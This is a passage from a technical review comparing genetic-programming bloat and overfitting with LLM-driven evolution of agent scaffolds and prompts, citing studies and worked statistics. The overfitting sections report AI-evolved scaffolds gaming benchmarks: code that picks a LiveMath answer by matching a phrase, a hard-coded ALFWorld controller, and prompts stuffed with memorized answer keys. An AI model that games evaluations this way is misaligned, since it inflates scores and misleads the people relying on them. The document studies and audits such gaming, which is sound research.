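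Soule and Heckendorn later measured both sides of this asymmetry. Removing a larger branch tended to do more damage, while the size of the inserted branch made little difference. Their experiments with single-node mutations also suggested that programs grow in response to destructive operators. According to Silva's review, their work gives some support to both theories.

In 2007, Poli, Stephen Dignum and others proposed crossover bias, an explanation of bloat that doesn't involve neutral code. On average, crossover inserts as much code as it removes, so it doesn't change the average program size. But repeated crossover produces many tiny programs, some with a single node, and a few long ones. Tiny programs almost never solve a problem of practical interest, so selection discards them and the average size of the survivors rises. Crossover then produces more tiny programs, and the cycle repeats.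 As the theory predicts, populations that started with this skewed mix of sizes bloated more easily than others.

### Bloat without crossover

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, argued that selection for fitness makes programs grow. They tested this on an artificial ant that has a limited time to eat the food along the Santa Fe trail, a broken path on a 32 by 32 grid. They compared evolution with and without selection for fitness and found that selection caused the tendency to grow. In further experiments the same year, they used mutation to make the new programs and reached the same conclusion, so crossover can't be the only cause.

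Their explanation is that far more long programs than short ones reach any given score. This matters once good programs are hard to improve, because most of the children that survive then only match their parents' score. Formulas built only from the logical operation NAND show how quickly the number of programs grows with length. With three input variables, there are 3,402 different trees with five leaves and about 287 million with ten. According to Poli and colleagues, the share of such trees that computes any particular function settles at a fixed level as the trees get longer. The number of trees that compute the same function therefore grows about as fast as the total number of trees, and a search that wanders among equally good programs drifts toward longer ones.

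Walter Tackett had already found that programs grow faster under stronger selection and don't bloat when the search ignores fitness. Silva points out that all the theories of bloat, including the ones about crossover, depend on selection for fitness. Without it, a padded program gains nothing from being protected, and nothing removes the tiny programs that crossover makes.

Langdon and colleagues concluded that bloat is generally inherent in any search over variable-length programs, as long as the search itself is unbiased. Language models probably don't meet that condition, because they have learned habits about how much to write.

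### How selection changes the average size

A theorem that George Price published in 1970, for biological evolution, gives the size of the effect. Let ℓ be the size of a program and f its fitness, with higher values better, and let a bar mark the average over a population of N programs. Suppose each program gets copies in proportion to its fitness, so that program i gets f_i divided by the average fitness. The expected change in average size from selection alone is then

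$$\Delta\bar{\ell}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ell_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}-\bar{\ell}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f}.$$

The covariance of size and fitness is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when larger programs tend to score higher.

If four programs have sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitness 1, 1, 2 and 2, their average size is 25 and their average fitness is 1.5. Size times fitness averages 42.5, so the covariance of size and fitness is 42.5 − 37.5 = 5. Dividing this by the average fitness gives 3.3, so the average size rises from 25 to 28.3.

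Without new programs, this growth soon stops. The average size is 31 after another round of selection, and it approaches 35 as the two smaller programs disappear. The remaining two differ in size but have the same fitness, so the covariance falls to zero.

Poli and colleagues show that under ordinary subtree crossover, average program size changes as if selection alone were acting. A theory of bloat therefore has to explain why size and fitness stay correlated. In the crossover bias theory, for example, crossover keeps producing tiny, unfit programs, so larger programs tend to be fitter.

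The theorem does not distinguish bloat from useful growth. In the example, average fitness also rises after one round, from 1.5 to 1.67, and the larger programs may well need their extra nodes. Removing the extra code and scoring the programs again would show whether they do.

### What changes when a proposer makes the edits

A proposer has no reason to add and remove equal amounts. Let d be the average number of nodes or lines that an edit adds to a given program. The full form of Price's equation then has a second term:

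$$\Delta\bar{\ell}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f}+\frac{\overline{f\,d}}{\bar f}$$

If every edit in the four-program example adds five nodes, the average size rises from 25 to 33.3. If the four programs were equally fit, the first term would be zero, but the average would still rise by five nodes per round. A proposer that tends to add more than it removes can therefore cause bloat without selection, which crossover in GP cannot do.

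The crossover bias theory from genetic programming doesn't apply to an LLM proposer, because the proposer doesn't fill the population with one-line scaffolds. The theory that bloat protects programs against crossover mostly doesn't apply either. A proposer chooses where to edit, so useless code doesn't draw harmful changes away from the working part.

Removal bias takes another form in prompts, where deleting a rule may break a task that the agent now passes, while adding a rule that seldom applies is usually safe. A proposer can spot a function that nothing calls, but it has no equivalent check for prompts. Every word of a prompt enters the model's computation, so none of it is inviable in Silva's sense. To find out whether a paragraph matters, someone has to remove it and rerun the tasks, and the scores are noisy. If this reasoning is right, prompts and memories should bloat more than code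 does.

Langdon and Poli's argument also applies to agent scaffolds, because it needs only selection, a fixed evaluator and candidates of variable length. It predicts that growth will continue after the score has leveled off. But it assumes that the search samples solutions without a bias toward short or long ones. A model that tends to write compact code could keep finding short solutions even though long ones vastly outnumber them.

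Tackett gave a simpler explanation for useless code in GP, called hitchhiking, in which the code spreads because it happens to be next to something useful. This fits scaffold evolution well because a proposer's edit may contain one helpful change and three pointless ones, and the loop accepts or rejects the edit as a whole.

The rule for accepting edits should affect how much a scaffold bloats. GEPA keeps a new prompt only if it beats its parent on the same batch of tasks, much like Soule and Foster's strict crossover. A useless addition is accepted only if it comes with a helpful change or the score rises by luck. The same is true of a useful cleanup, because removing neutral text doesn't raise the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every child that can still edit code, so it accepts far more useless additions, and more cleanups as well. Whether additions or cleanups dominate depends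 on the proposer's habits.

### Prompts that keep growing

In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) tracked both prompt length and score over a search. Their method repeatedly revises a single prompt. In each round, the executor, GPT-4.1, answers every question in a training set. Another model explains each wrong answer, and the system groups the explanations into a report of recurring failures. The proposer then rewrites the prompt, given this report and all the earlier ones. The final prompt is the version that scores best on a separate development set.

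The three tasks were HotPotQA, where the answer requires combining several passages of text; LiveBench-Math; and Formula, a set of financial calculations. Prompts tended to get longer on all three. On HotPotQA and Formula, the largest gain came early, and the development score then stayed fairly stable while the prompt kept growing. On LiveBench-Math, the score improved overall but fluctuated a lot, and later, longer prompts did not always score higher than earlier, shorter ones.

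The first two cases closely match the definition of bloat. They occurred even though the proposer's prompt included an instruction to prefer revising, merging, deleting or reorganizing existing rules over adding broad new ones.

This looks like growth with little selection. Each version builds on the one before it, and the method has no step that rejects a revision for scoring worse. The proposer receives the scores and may undo a bad change, which is a weak form of selection. But the method doesn't select among a population of long and short prompts, so the covariance term in Price's equation is close to zero, and most of the growth must come from the proposer's edits.

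Judging from the failure reports, some of the extra text may come from repeated attempts to fix the same failures. The failures that lasted longest were mostly task-specific reasoning errors, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suspect that prompting alone may not fix some of them. A proposer that is given the same failure in every report may write another rule each time. On Formula, many different failures also led to similar safeguards, which can easily produce overlapping rules.

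Much of the growth was still useful. On HotPotQA with GPT-5 as the proposer, the prompt went from three short instructions to ten, most of them detailed, and accuracy on held-out questions rose from 55.5% to 68.4%. But one rule, that the answer should be the shortest matching piece of text, appears three times in the final prompt: under answer extraction, in a final checklist, and in the description of the output. The repeats look like neutral text, though they could be helping, since a model may follow a rule more reliably when it is repeated. Only a test without the repeats would show whether they help.

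The proposer's memory also grows, because each round appends a report. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues limit this by storing only summary scores and the failure groups that account for more than a tenth of all diagnoses. Memory still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but it stayed manageable in their runs. Free-form notes have no such filter, and without one, files can accumulate diffs within diffs, as they did in the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

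The same reasoning applies to instruction files such as AGENTS.md, where developers store a project's rules for a coding agent. After someone adds a line in response to a mistake, nothing indicates when that line is no longer needed. Deleting it has no visible benefit and carries some risk, so these files should tend to grow, although this is a prediction rather than a measured trend.

### Patches longer than the human ones

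*Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much code models write compared with a person solving the same problem. It covers the models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all running in the same simple scaffold, and includes only the tasks they solved. For each solved task, the researchers divided the length of the model's patch in characters by the length of the developer's patch. They first removed newly added files, changes to tests and anything that wasn't Python, so stray debugging scripts did not inflate the result.

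On average, the models' patches were consistently longer than the developers'. A few extreme cases can't explain this, because more than 15% of every model's successful patches were over one and a half times the length of the developer's. The ratio of model to developer patch length had little relation to how many tasks a model solved. It also tended to be higher for more recently released models, which is evidence that better models alone won't fix the excess length.

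Wang, Yang and colleagues then asked two models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, why the longer patches were long. A patch could have several causes:

| Judged cause | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|
| Wordy implementation of the same fix | about 60% |
| Changes beyond what the task needed | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code, such as needless checks | 20–30% |
| Excessive comments and documentation | 20–30% |
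| Unnecessary abstractions | about 10% |

These figures probably overstate the waste. The instructions to the judges described the developer's patch as minimal and optimal, so the judges had to treat any extra code as a fault. Some of that code may be useful. In a separate check, both judges found that the model's patch behaved differently from the developer's in 57% of the solved tasks. A patch that is longer because it handles an extra case is not bloated in the GP sense, even if nobody asked for that case to be handled.

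The wordiness is still relevant to scaffolds that edit themselves, because an agent's edit to its own code is the same kind of patch. Each patch in the study starts from a repository that people wrote, so the study measures the proposer's habit, the d in Price's equation, without inheritance or selection. This habit alone leads to fairly slow growth. Suppose a scaffold of 1,000 lines goes through ten edits that each need 20 new lines. It would end at 1,200 lines if every edit were as short as necessary, and at 1,300 if every edit were one and a half times that long. Crossover in GP can produce faster growth because the branches it inserts come from the population and get larger as the programs do.

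A proposer that has to work around its own clutter could create a similar feedback loop, most likely through defensive code. Each needless check adds a path through the program that later edits have to preserve, and the earlier comparison with developers' fixes found that models often keep old code behind a condition instead of deleting it.

### Evolved programs that stayed small

Language-model searches don't always produce longer programs. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved Python functions to land a spacecraft on a pad in LunarLander, a simple simulation. GPT-4o wrote the changes. In the most successful method, EvoEngineer, it also received statistics on earlier flights, an analysis of the failures and hints about the task.

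With about 45 model calls, EvoEngineer's programs earned an average reward of 66.6 and landed safely 40% of the time. A search with about 200 calls produced a program with a reward of 143.6 and a 70% success rate. In their discussion, Guo and colleagues say that code length fell from 80 lines to 59 over the same increase in calls. They suggest that early rounds make coarse improvements and later ones remove redundant logic.

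If this is correct, the proposer simplified a program while improving it, which GP does only by chance. But the paper's table of results gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter EvoEngineer runs, not 80. By those figures, the longer search produced a larger program. The comparison is also between separate searches, not between an ancestor and its descendant, and it covers only one small problem. The case shows that 59 lines were enough for a fairly good landing program, but it is weak evidence that evolution made the code shorter.

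The modest growth in EvoTrace is better evidence against runaway bloat. Code may have grown less than the prompts because useless code is easier to recognize than useless text. The tasks could equally explain the difference, since a program for one fixed problem has a natural size, while more advice can always be added to a prompt. Evolved scaffold code also does not always stay compact. One scaffold in the next section grew from 66 lines to 503.

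### What the extra length costs

In GP, bloat mainly wastes computing time, because larger programs take longer to run. It also wastes attempts at variation. If nine-tenths of a program's nodes are inviable, about nine in ten random cuts fall where changing the code makes no difference. Silva warns that storing, evaluating and swapping useless code can use up the resources needed to find better programs.

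The effect of bloat on a scaffold depends on where the extra material is. An unused function adds almost no running time and matters mainly when the proposer has to read it. A useless passage in the main prompt goes to the model with every call. Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 unnecessary tokens, an agent makes 50 calls per task, and a search tests 60 scaffolds on 100 tasks each. The search then processes 300 million extra tokens. Providers often charge less for repeated text that they have stored from an earlier call, but it still adds to the bill. The extra tokens also continue to add to it after the search, for as long as anyone uses the agent.

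Useless steps add waiting time. If an evolved scaffold checks every answer twice, the second check is another model call that usually can't start until the first has finished. A search that scores only the number of solved tasks will keep the second check even if it never catches an error.

Inviable code in a GP tree has no effect on the output, however much of it there is, but irrelevant text in a long prompt can distract the model from the instructions that matter, and it takes up room in the context window. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' experiments show no clear damage of this kind, since on two of the three tasks the development scores leveled off instead of falling.

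## Overfitting to the fitness cases

A program can pass every fitness case and still be wrong. In the toy example from *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, the system compares each formula with x² + x + 1 at 21 values of x, spaced 0.1 apart. Now take the formula

$$p(x)=x^2+x+1+\sin(10\pi x).$$

The sine term is zero at every multiple of 0.1, so this formula matches the target in all 21 cases. At x = 0.05, halfway between two cases, it is off by 1. A GP system with sine among its functions would score the formula as a perfect fit and end the run.

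This is overfitting. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, describe overfitted models as having low error on the training data and high error elsewhere. They also warn that GP's protected operators guarantee good behavior only on the training data. For example, a formula that divides by x − 0.55 looks harmless on the 21 cases because none of them makes the divisor zero, but its output grows without limit as x approaches 0.55. Protected division only handles the case where the divisor is exactly zero.

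Dabhi and Chaudhary cite work that found overfitting and bloat to be independent, so fixing one need not fix the other. Some GP researchers had expected the two to go together, because a longer program has more room for details of the training data. In the toy example, the formula with the sine term is wrong even though it is short. Attaching a thousand nodes of neutral code to x² + x + 1 would bloat it without making it wrong anywhere.

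When GP writes or repairs ordinary software, a test suite takes the place of the 21 points and leaves similar gaps. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests are (3, 1), (5, 2) and (9, 4). A program that always returns the first number passes all three. Similarly, if a program crashes on a rare file format and no test checks that it can read that format, GP can stop the crash by deleting the code that reads it. Searches that use language models have the same problem, as the private tests in EvoTrace showed.

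### Memorized cases, benchmark patterns and luck

A search can overfit in three ways. It can memorize single cases, as when a proposer reads a failed question in a trace and writes the answer into the prompt. It can pick up a pattern that holds across the benchmark but is unrelated to the intended task. For example, if the longest answer in a multiple-choice test is usually right, a rule to pick the longest answer also works on questions the search has never seen. It can also keep a candidate that scored well by luck. Such a candidate may have no defect, but it is no better than others the search discarded.

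Different tests expose these sources:

| Source of the gain | New attempts at the same tasks | New tasks from the same benchmark | Tasks built in another way for the same purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized cases | Gain stays | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Benchmark pattern | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain disappears |
| Lucky score | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
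| Real improvement | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain stays |

Most held-out sets contain new tasks from the same benchmark. They expose memorization and luck, but exploiting a pattern shared across the benchmark raises scores on them just as a real improvement would.

### How selection keeps lucky scores

Suppose a search produces 100 scaffolds that are all equally good, each with a 60% chance of solving any task. It scores each of them once on 50 tasks, and the scores are independent. The standard deviation of one score is

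$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}}\approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best scaffold should therefore score about

$$0.60+2.51\times 0.069\approx 0.77.$$

The search reports a scaffold that solves 77% of its tasks. On new attempts it solves 60%, like the other 99.

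A search can appear to make steady progress without improving the system. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes a loop that starts from one system and accepts a change whenever its score beats the best so far. If the loop tries 99 changes that make no difference, it accepts 4.2 of them on average, and each acceptance raises the reported score.

The number of tasks matters more than the number of candidate scaffolds. The best of 1,000 scaffolds would score about 82% on 50 tasks, while the best of 100 would score only about 65% on 500 tasks.

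The 77% estimate is high for real searches because it assumes that scores are independent. A child scaffold shares most of its code with its parent and tends to pass the same tasks. Chen and colleagues note that if all the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing. Real tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 10, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its true average is still 60%, but only the last 20 tasks add noise, so the best of 100 would score about 71%.

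One of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed measured the selection effect directly by rerunning the best candidates from a system named Athanor. For 19 of 23 candidates, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Without a selection effect, this would have been true of roughly half.

### Splitting a gain into its parts

A search that keeps the top score doesn't identify which of these sources produced it. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for identifying the source afterwards. The procedure also deals with a problem that hardly arose in GP, which is that an evolved scaffold may score higher simply because it calls the model more often, for instance by asking the same question five times and taking the most common answer.

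The procedure compares four scaffolds on the search set. H₀ is the scaffold the search started from, and Ĥ is the one it ended with. The third gives H₀ as much computation as Ĥ uses, for example by running it several times per task. The fourth is Ĥ with every detected shortcut disabled and everything else left alone. If S is the score on the search set, the total gain S(Ĥ) − S(H₀) is the sum of

$$O=S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}),\quad T=S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0),\quad G=S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}}).$$

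O is the part of the measured gain due to overfitting, T is the part that extra computation alone would have produced, and G is the remainder. A language-model agent reads the evolved code and prompts, looks for shortcuts and disables them. A person checks the agent's work when it matches the computation and when it disables the shortcuts. The agent can disable only the shortcuts it finds, so O is a lower bound on overfitting and G is an upper bound on real improvement.

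Ding and colleagues applied this to three methods of scaffold evolution. Meta-Harness, described earlier, rewrites a scaffold's code. SkillOpt edits only a document of instructions, called a skill. AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering) changes prompts, tools, skills and memory. They tested 25 settings across 11 executors and four benchmarks, and the search-set score rose significantly in 21. In those 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 settings.

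The averages hide how much depends on the benchmark. Grouping the published figures by benchmark gives this:

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (listing varied, creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
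| SWE-bench Verified (changes to real code) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Thirteen of the 21 settings used ALFWorld or LiveMath. The overall share of overfitting would have been much lower with more coding tasks and fewer of those, so 54% is not an estimate for scaffold evolution in general. The table is better evidence that a search overfits in whatever ways the benchmark allows.

### An answer that was always right

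LiveMath had an unusually good shortcut. In 21 of the 35 search-set questions, one of the choices was that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this choice was the right answer every time it appeared.

All three methods learned to favor the choice containing the phrase. Meta-Harness wrote code that searches the choices for the phrase and returns the match without calling the model. SkillOpt made that choice the default, to be rejected only under narrow conditions. AHE added instructions to the prompt that called the choice a serious candidate and said when to pick it. Using a strong model did not prevent overfitting. AHE used Claude Opus 4.8 as both proposer and executor, and by this measure its whole gain of 48.6 percentage points was overfitting.

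The held-out questions had the same flaw. The choice appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was right every time. With the smallest executor, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, the scaffold evolved by Meta-Harness answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall test score of about 60% would have looked like a large gain in mathematical reasoning.

The proposer could notice the repetition because it saw the questions and the correct answers in the traces. The same pattern ended up as code, as a skill and as a prompt, so limiting the search to one part of the scaffold probably would not have prevented it.

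### A scaffold that stopped calling the model

ALFWorld gives an agent household chores in a text simulator, such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness turned a 66-line scaffold for the same small Qwen model into a 503-line one that solved every task in the search set without ever calling the model.

The 503 lines are an ordinary hand-coded controller. One table lists the likely locations of 47 kinds of object, such as countertops and dining tables for tomatoes. A few rules match words in the task, sending the agent to the microwave for "heat" and to the sink for "clean". The rest of the code tracks what the agent has seen and picks its next move. The score rose as the code grew, so the growth was not bloat in the GP sense.

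The controller also solved 93.3% of the held-out games. Ding and colleagues kept some kinds of task out of the search set, including those that require cooling an object, yet the controller has a rule that sends such objects to the fridge. The researchers suspect that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, had learned about this well-known benchmark in training and wrote that knowledge into the scaffold. GP has no equivalent way to overfit.

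Whether the controller counts as overfitting or improvement depends on a judgment about the intended task, which someone has to make before interpreting the scores. If the goal is to finish ALFWorld's chores, the controller is an excellent result, because it does so in nearly every new game at almost no cost. But people use ALFWorld to measure how well an agent plans in unfamiliar surroundings. By that standard the controller is overfitted, because it recognizes tasks by fixed wording and would fail in a house whose objects had other names.

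### More calls, and better code

CREATE rewards long lists of good and varied answers. The scaffold that Meta-Harness evolved for Claude Haiku 4.5 calls the model 20 times per question with differently worded prompts and pools the answers. Giving the starting scaffold the same amount of computation recovered 49% of the gain. With a larger Qwen model, the starting scaffold did better than the evolved one when given equal computation. The evolved scaffold's gains hold on new questions, but much of the improvement was available without a search. SkillOpt, which can't add calls, made no significant gain on CREATE with either executor.

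SWE-bench Verified gave the best results. One 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose by 33.3 points, and 94% of this gain was remainder. Its scaffold had learned to detect when the model's output was in a format it couldn't read, which would help on any coding task.

A smaller Qwen model solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks, a gain of 27.1 points. By the published percentages, three of these came from a shortcut, three from extra computation and seven from the other changes, including a warning when an edit has changed nothing. The shortcut was a rule in the scaffold that told the model to trim any patch that added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more, because successful fixes in the search set were short. Ding and colleagues count the rule as overfitting, since it would discourage a correct fix that has to be long. The rule might still help on other tasks, because models tend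 to write longer patches than developers do.

A large remainder does not guarantee that a scaffold will do better on new tasks. Two other Qwen models gained four and six tasks on the SWE-bench search set, and the procedure found no shortcuts or extra computation, so it counted the whole gain as remainder. But on held-out tasks, both evolved scaffolds did worse than the scaffold they started from. Luck is a likely reason. The audit can't detect luck because it only looks for shortcuts in the scaffold. The significance test doesn't reliably detect it either, because it compares the winner with the starting scaffold without accounting for the winner having been selected from many candidates.

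Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 settings and less than half as large in eight. In four settings the evolved scaffold did worse than its starting point.

### Evolution against repeated attempts

An evolutionary search tries each task many times, so some of its success may come from the number of tries. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave evolution and simpler methods the same budget of five attempts per task. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the 89 command-line tasks that Meta-Harness used for both search and evaluation. The executors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and all methods started from a scaffold with a single command-line tool.

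In one condition, the methods got no feedback from the benchmark's tests, and the model had to judge its own work. In the other, the tests guided the search, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The averages over the three models, in percent of tasks solved, were these:

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
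| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks (AHE) | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revising the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, evolving a shared scaffold was slightly worse than leaving it unchanged. With GPT-5.4, the score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, evolution seems to add more than 11 points, but making five attempts with an unchanged scaffold adds over 14. When Wang and colleagues instead measured the average success rate of a single attempt, AHE reached 69.7%, about two points above the starting scaffold.

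This comparison is unfair to evolution in one respect, because a search is paid for once and a better scaffold then helps with every later task, whereas five attempts per task cost five times as much every time. That advantage depends on the scaffold helping with tasks that weren't in the search. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the winner and 34 for the final measurement. On those 34, the starting and evolved scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. With the evolved scaffold, Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

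With 34 tasks, two runs and three models, each average covers 204 attempts. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of almost 5 points. The true noise is smaller, since some tasks are nearly always solved and others almost never, but the experiment could still easily miss a gain of two or three points. At least for AHE with five rounds, it rules out anything like the double-digit gains reported for searches on their own search sets.

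Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench may leave little for a scaffold to improve, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. That may be true of strong models, but on the earlier version of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5's results depended heavily on which of two hand-written scaffolds it used.

### Games where fitting the task is the goal

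The same researchers found that evolution clearly beat repeated attempts on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Agents score higher when they need fewer actions compared with a person, and each had 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games when it revised only its solution and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its scaffold during play. Allowing this also raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 21.1 to 38.2.

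Most of the useful changes were new tools. One compares two frames to show what an action changed, and another records how the game's states connect. When GPT-5.6 Terra could change only its memory, its score rose much less, to 25.9. On five longer games from EdgeBench, with 12 hours per run, rewriting the scaffold raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

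In these experiments, each game had its own scaffold, which was scored on that same game. The fitness case was the intended task, so the agent needed rules that worked in that game, even if they worked nowhere else. The results show that language models can write scaffold code that helps a great deal, but the experiments didn't test whether any of it would help in another game.

### Gains that carried over

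Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, tried to prevent overfitting by restricting the proposer's edits. HarnessCompass bans any edit that names a task, a test, or a function or file from the code under repair, and any branch triggered by words found only in particular tasks. Before writing an edit, the proposer must assess whether it would still help with an unfamiliar software library. Advice must go into prompts or memory, where the agent reads it as advice. Tools and control code may only add abilities, such as running a test or installing a missing package.

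After a failure, the executor also reports where the scaffold hindered it, and the search keeps only the reports that the trace supports. In each round, the search edits code and written guidance separately, then merges the useful changes.

Zhang and colleagues picked 50 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified for the search and held out the other 450. GPT-5.4 filled every role, with its extended reasoning turned off. On the held-out tasks, the starting scaffold solved 51.6% and the evolved one 60.4%. AHE, with four times as many rounds, reached 54.7%. Adding the parts one at a time gave these gains in percentage points:

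| Version | Gain on the 50 search tasks | Gain on the 450 held-out tasks | Share that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | 9.0 | 3.1 | 34% |
| Ban on task-specific edits | 8.0 | 6.8 | 85% |
| Ban, plus the agent's own feedback | 12.0 | 4.2 | 35% |
| Ban, feedback and separate editing | 12.0 | 8.8 | 73% |

The last two versions scored the same on the search set, but one gained twice as much as the other on new tasks, a difference that the search results alone could not have shown. The drop after adding feedback also shows that the ban did not fully prevent overfitting. Reports about specific failures apparently led the proposer to make edits that obeyed the rules but still suited the 50 tasks better than other tasks.

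The final gain of 8.8 points on 450 tasks is too large to be noise. The smaller differences between versions are less certain, since one task in the search set is worth 2 points. Zhang and colleagues moved the finished scaffold, unchanged, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it gained 3.4 points on the held-out tasks and 8 points on the 50 search tasks. With only 50 tasks, the difference may be chance, but it could also mean that the scaffold was still partly fitted to the search tasks after the change of model.

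The held-out tasks come from the same 12 code repositories as the search tasks, and almost half of all 500 tasks come from one of them, Django, so a habit that suits Django would count as transfer. The study also compared the evolved scaffold only with its starting point and with AHE, so it doesn't show how much of the gain extra attempts alone would have produced.

### An answer key that earned nothing

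Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, kept test tasks more strictly separate from those used in optimization by dividing them by topic. Their agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. A report scores zero if its answer is wrong and otherwise up to 1, depending on whether the citations work, are relevant and support the claims. Lumer and colleagues used GEPA to evolve the prompts of the agent's planner and researcher, with 24 tasks for training and 24 for choosing the final prompts. The 500 test tasks covered 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other sets.

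The average test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two more searches with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112. The prompts had acquired rules that make sense for any topic: put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, and check that the cited page supports it.

Under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts", the proposer had also listed training questions with their answers and sources. This answer key took up 52% of the planner's prompt and 39% of the researcher's. The gain was 0.202 on the 24 tasks that chose the winner, far above the 0.079 on the test tasks. Those 24 tasks shared no topics with the training questions, which counts against memorization as the explanation. Lumer and colleagues also tested the key on the exact training questions it contained, where it had the best chance of helping, and the gain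 was only 0.090.

Most of the key was bloat by the definitions used here, and it probably couldn't have improved the agent's score. The agent got about 92% of the training questions right both before and after the search. It lost most of its points on citations, and knowing an answer in advance doesn't produce a better citation. The evolved prompts gained 0.071 on new questions from topics in the key and 0.154 on new questions from the other training topics, so the key may even have hurt performance.

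Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.202 and 0.079 to lucky scores, and a rough calculation supports them. The reported effect size implies that the gain on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average gain over 24 tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.065. The search produced six new candidates. If all six had been equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would have overstated that candidate's gain by about 0.08, which is two-thirds of the gap. The gap also varied from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three searches, as one would expect if it were due to luck.

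Two findings make the evolved agent's gain less impressive. A version of the prompts with only the general rules, without the memorized content, recovered 57% of the gain on 100 test tasks, but the sample is too small to rule out that this version gained nothing. The evolved agent also used 32% more tokens per question than the original. In Ding and colleagues' terms, some of the gain could be extra computation, and no experiment gave the original prompts the same amount of computation.

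### Why some gains carry over

The size of the search set doesn't explain the difference. The search on Terminal-Bench used 45 tasks plus 10 for choosing the winner, and it gained nothing on new tasks. HarnessCompass used 50 tasks, and the deep-research study used 24 plus 24.

The results fit better with the idea that a search takes the easiest route to a higher score. On LiveMath, a few lines of code settled 60% of the search questions, and no general skill in mathematics could match that. In ALFWorld, the objects and rules stay the same from game to game, so a lookup table beats a small model's judgment. HarnessCompass banned such shortcuts. In the deep-research study, the proposer could and did memorize answers, but the score depended on good citations, which a list of answers couldn't supply. With shortcuts banned or ineffective, only general rules could raise the score.

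Feedback also matters because the proposer can use it to decide what to fix. In the main deep-research experiments, the feedback listed which citations had failed and whether the problem was the link, the source's relevance or its support for the claim. Lumer and colleagues ran the search again with a single overall score in place of these details, and a gain of 0.075 on held-out tasks became a loss of 0.021. They ran each version only twice, but the direction makes sense. If the feedback shows that a page didn't support a claim, the proposer can write a rule about checking pages, but if it shows only that a task scored 0.4, the proposer has to guess what to fix, as GP always does.

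Detailed feedback can also cause overfitting. In HarnessCompass, the agent's reports raised the search score by 4 points but lowered the held-out score by 2.6 points until the final part of the system corrected for the overfitting.

AHE appears in both groups of studies and does poorly in each. It carried over about a third of its gain on SWE-bench Verified and none on Terminal-Bench. This suggests that the restrictions on editing account for much of HarnessCompass's success, since both methods started from the same scaffold and used the same model.

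How well a gain transfers also depends on how different the new tasks are. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) evolved a scaffold for long engineering tasks, scored from 0 to 1. They ran four rounds using just three tasks, all about making software run faster. The average gain was 0.12 on those three tasks and 0.06 on other tasks of the same family. With a different executor it was 0.03. They saw no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task, such as building models or solving puzzles.

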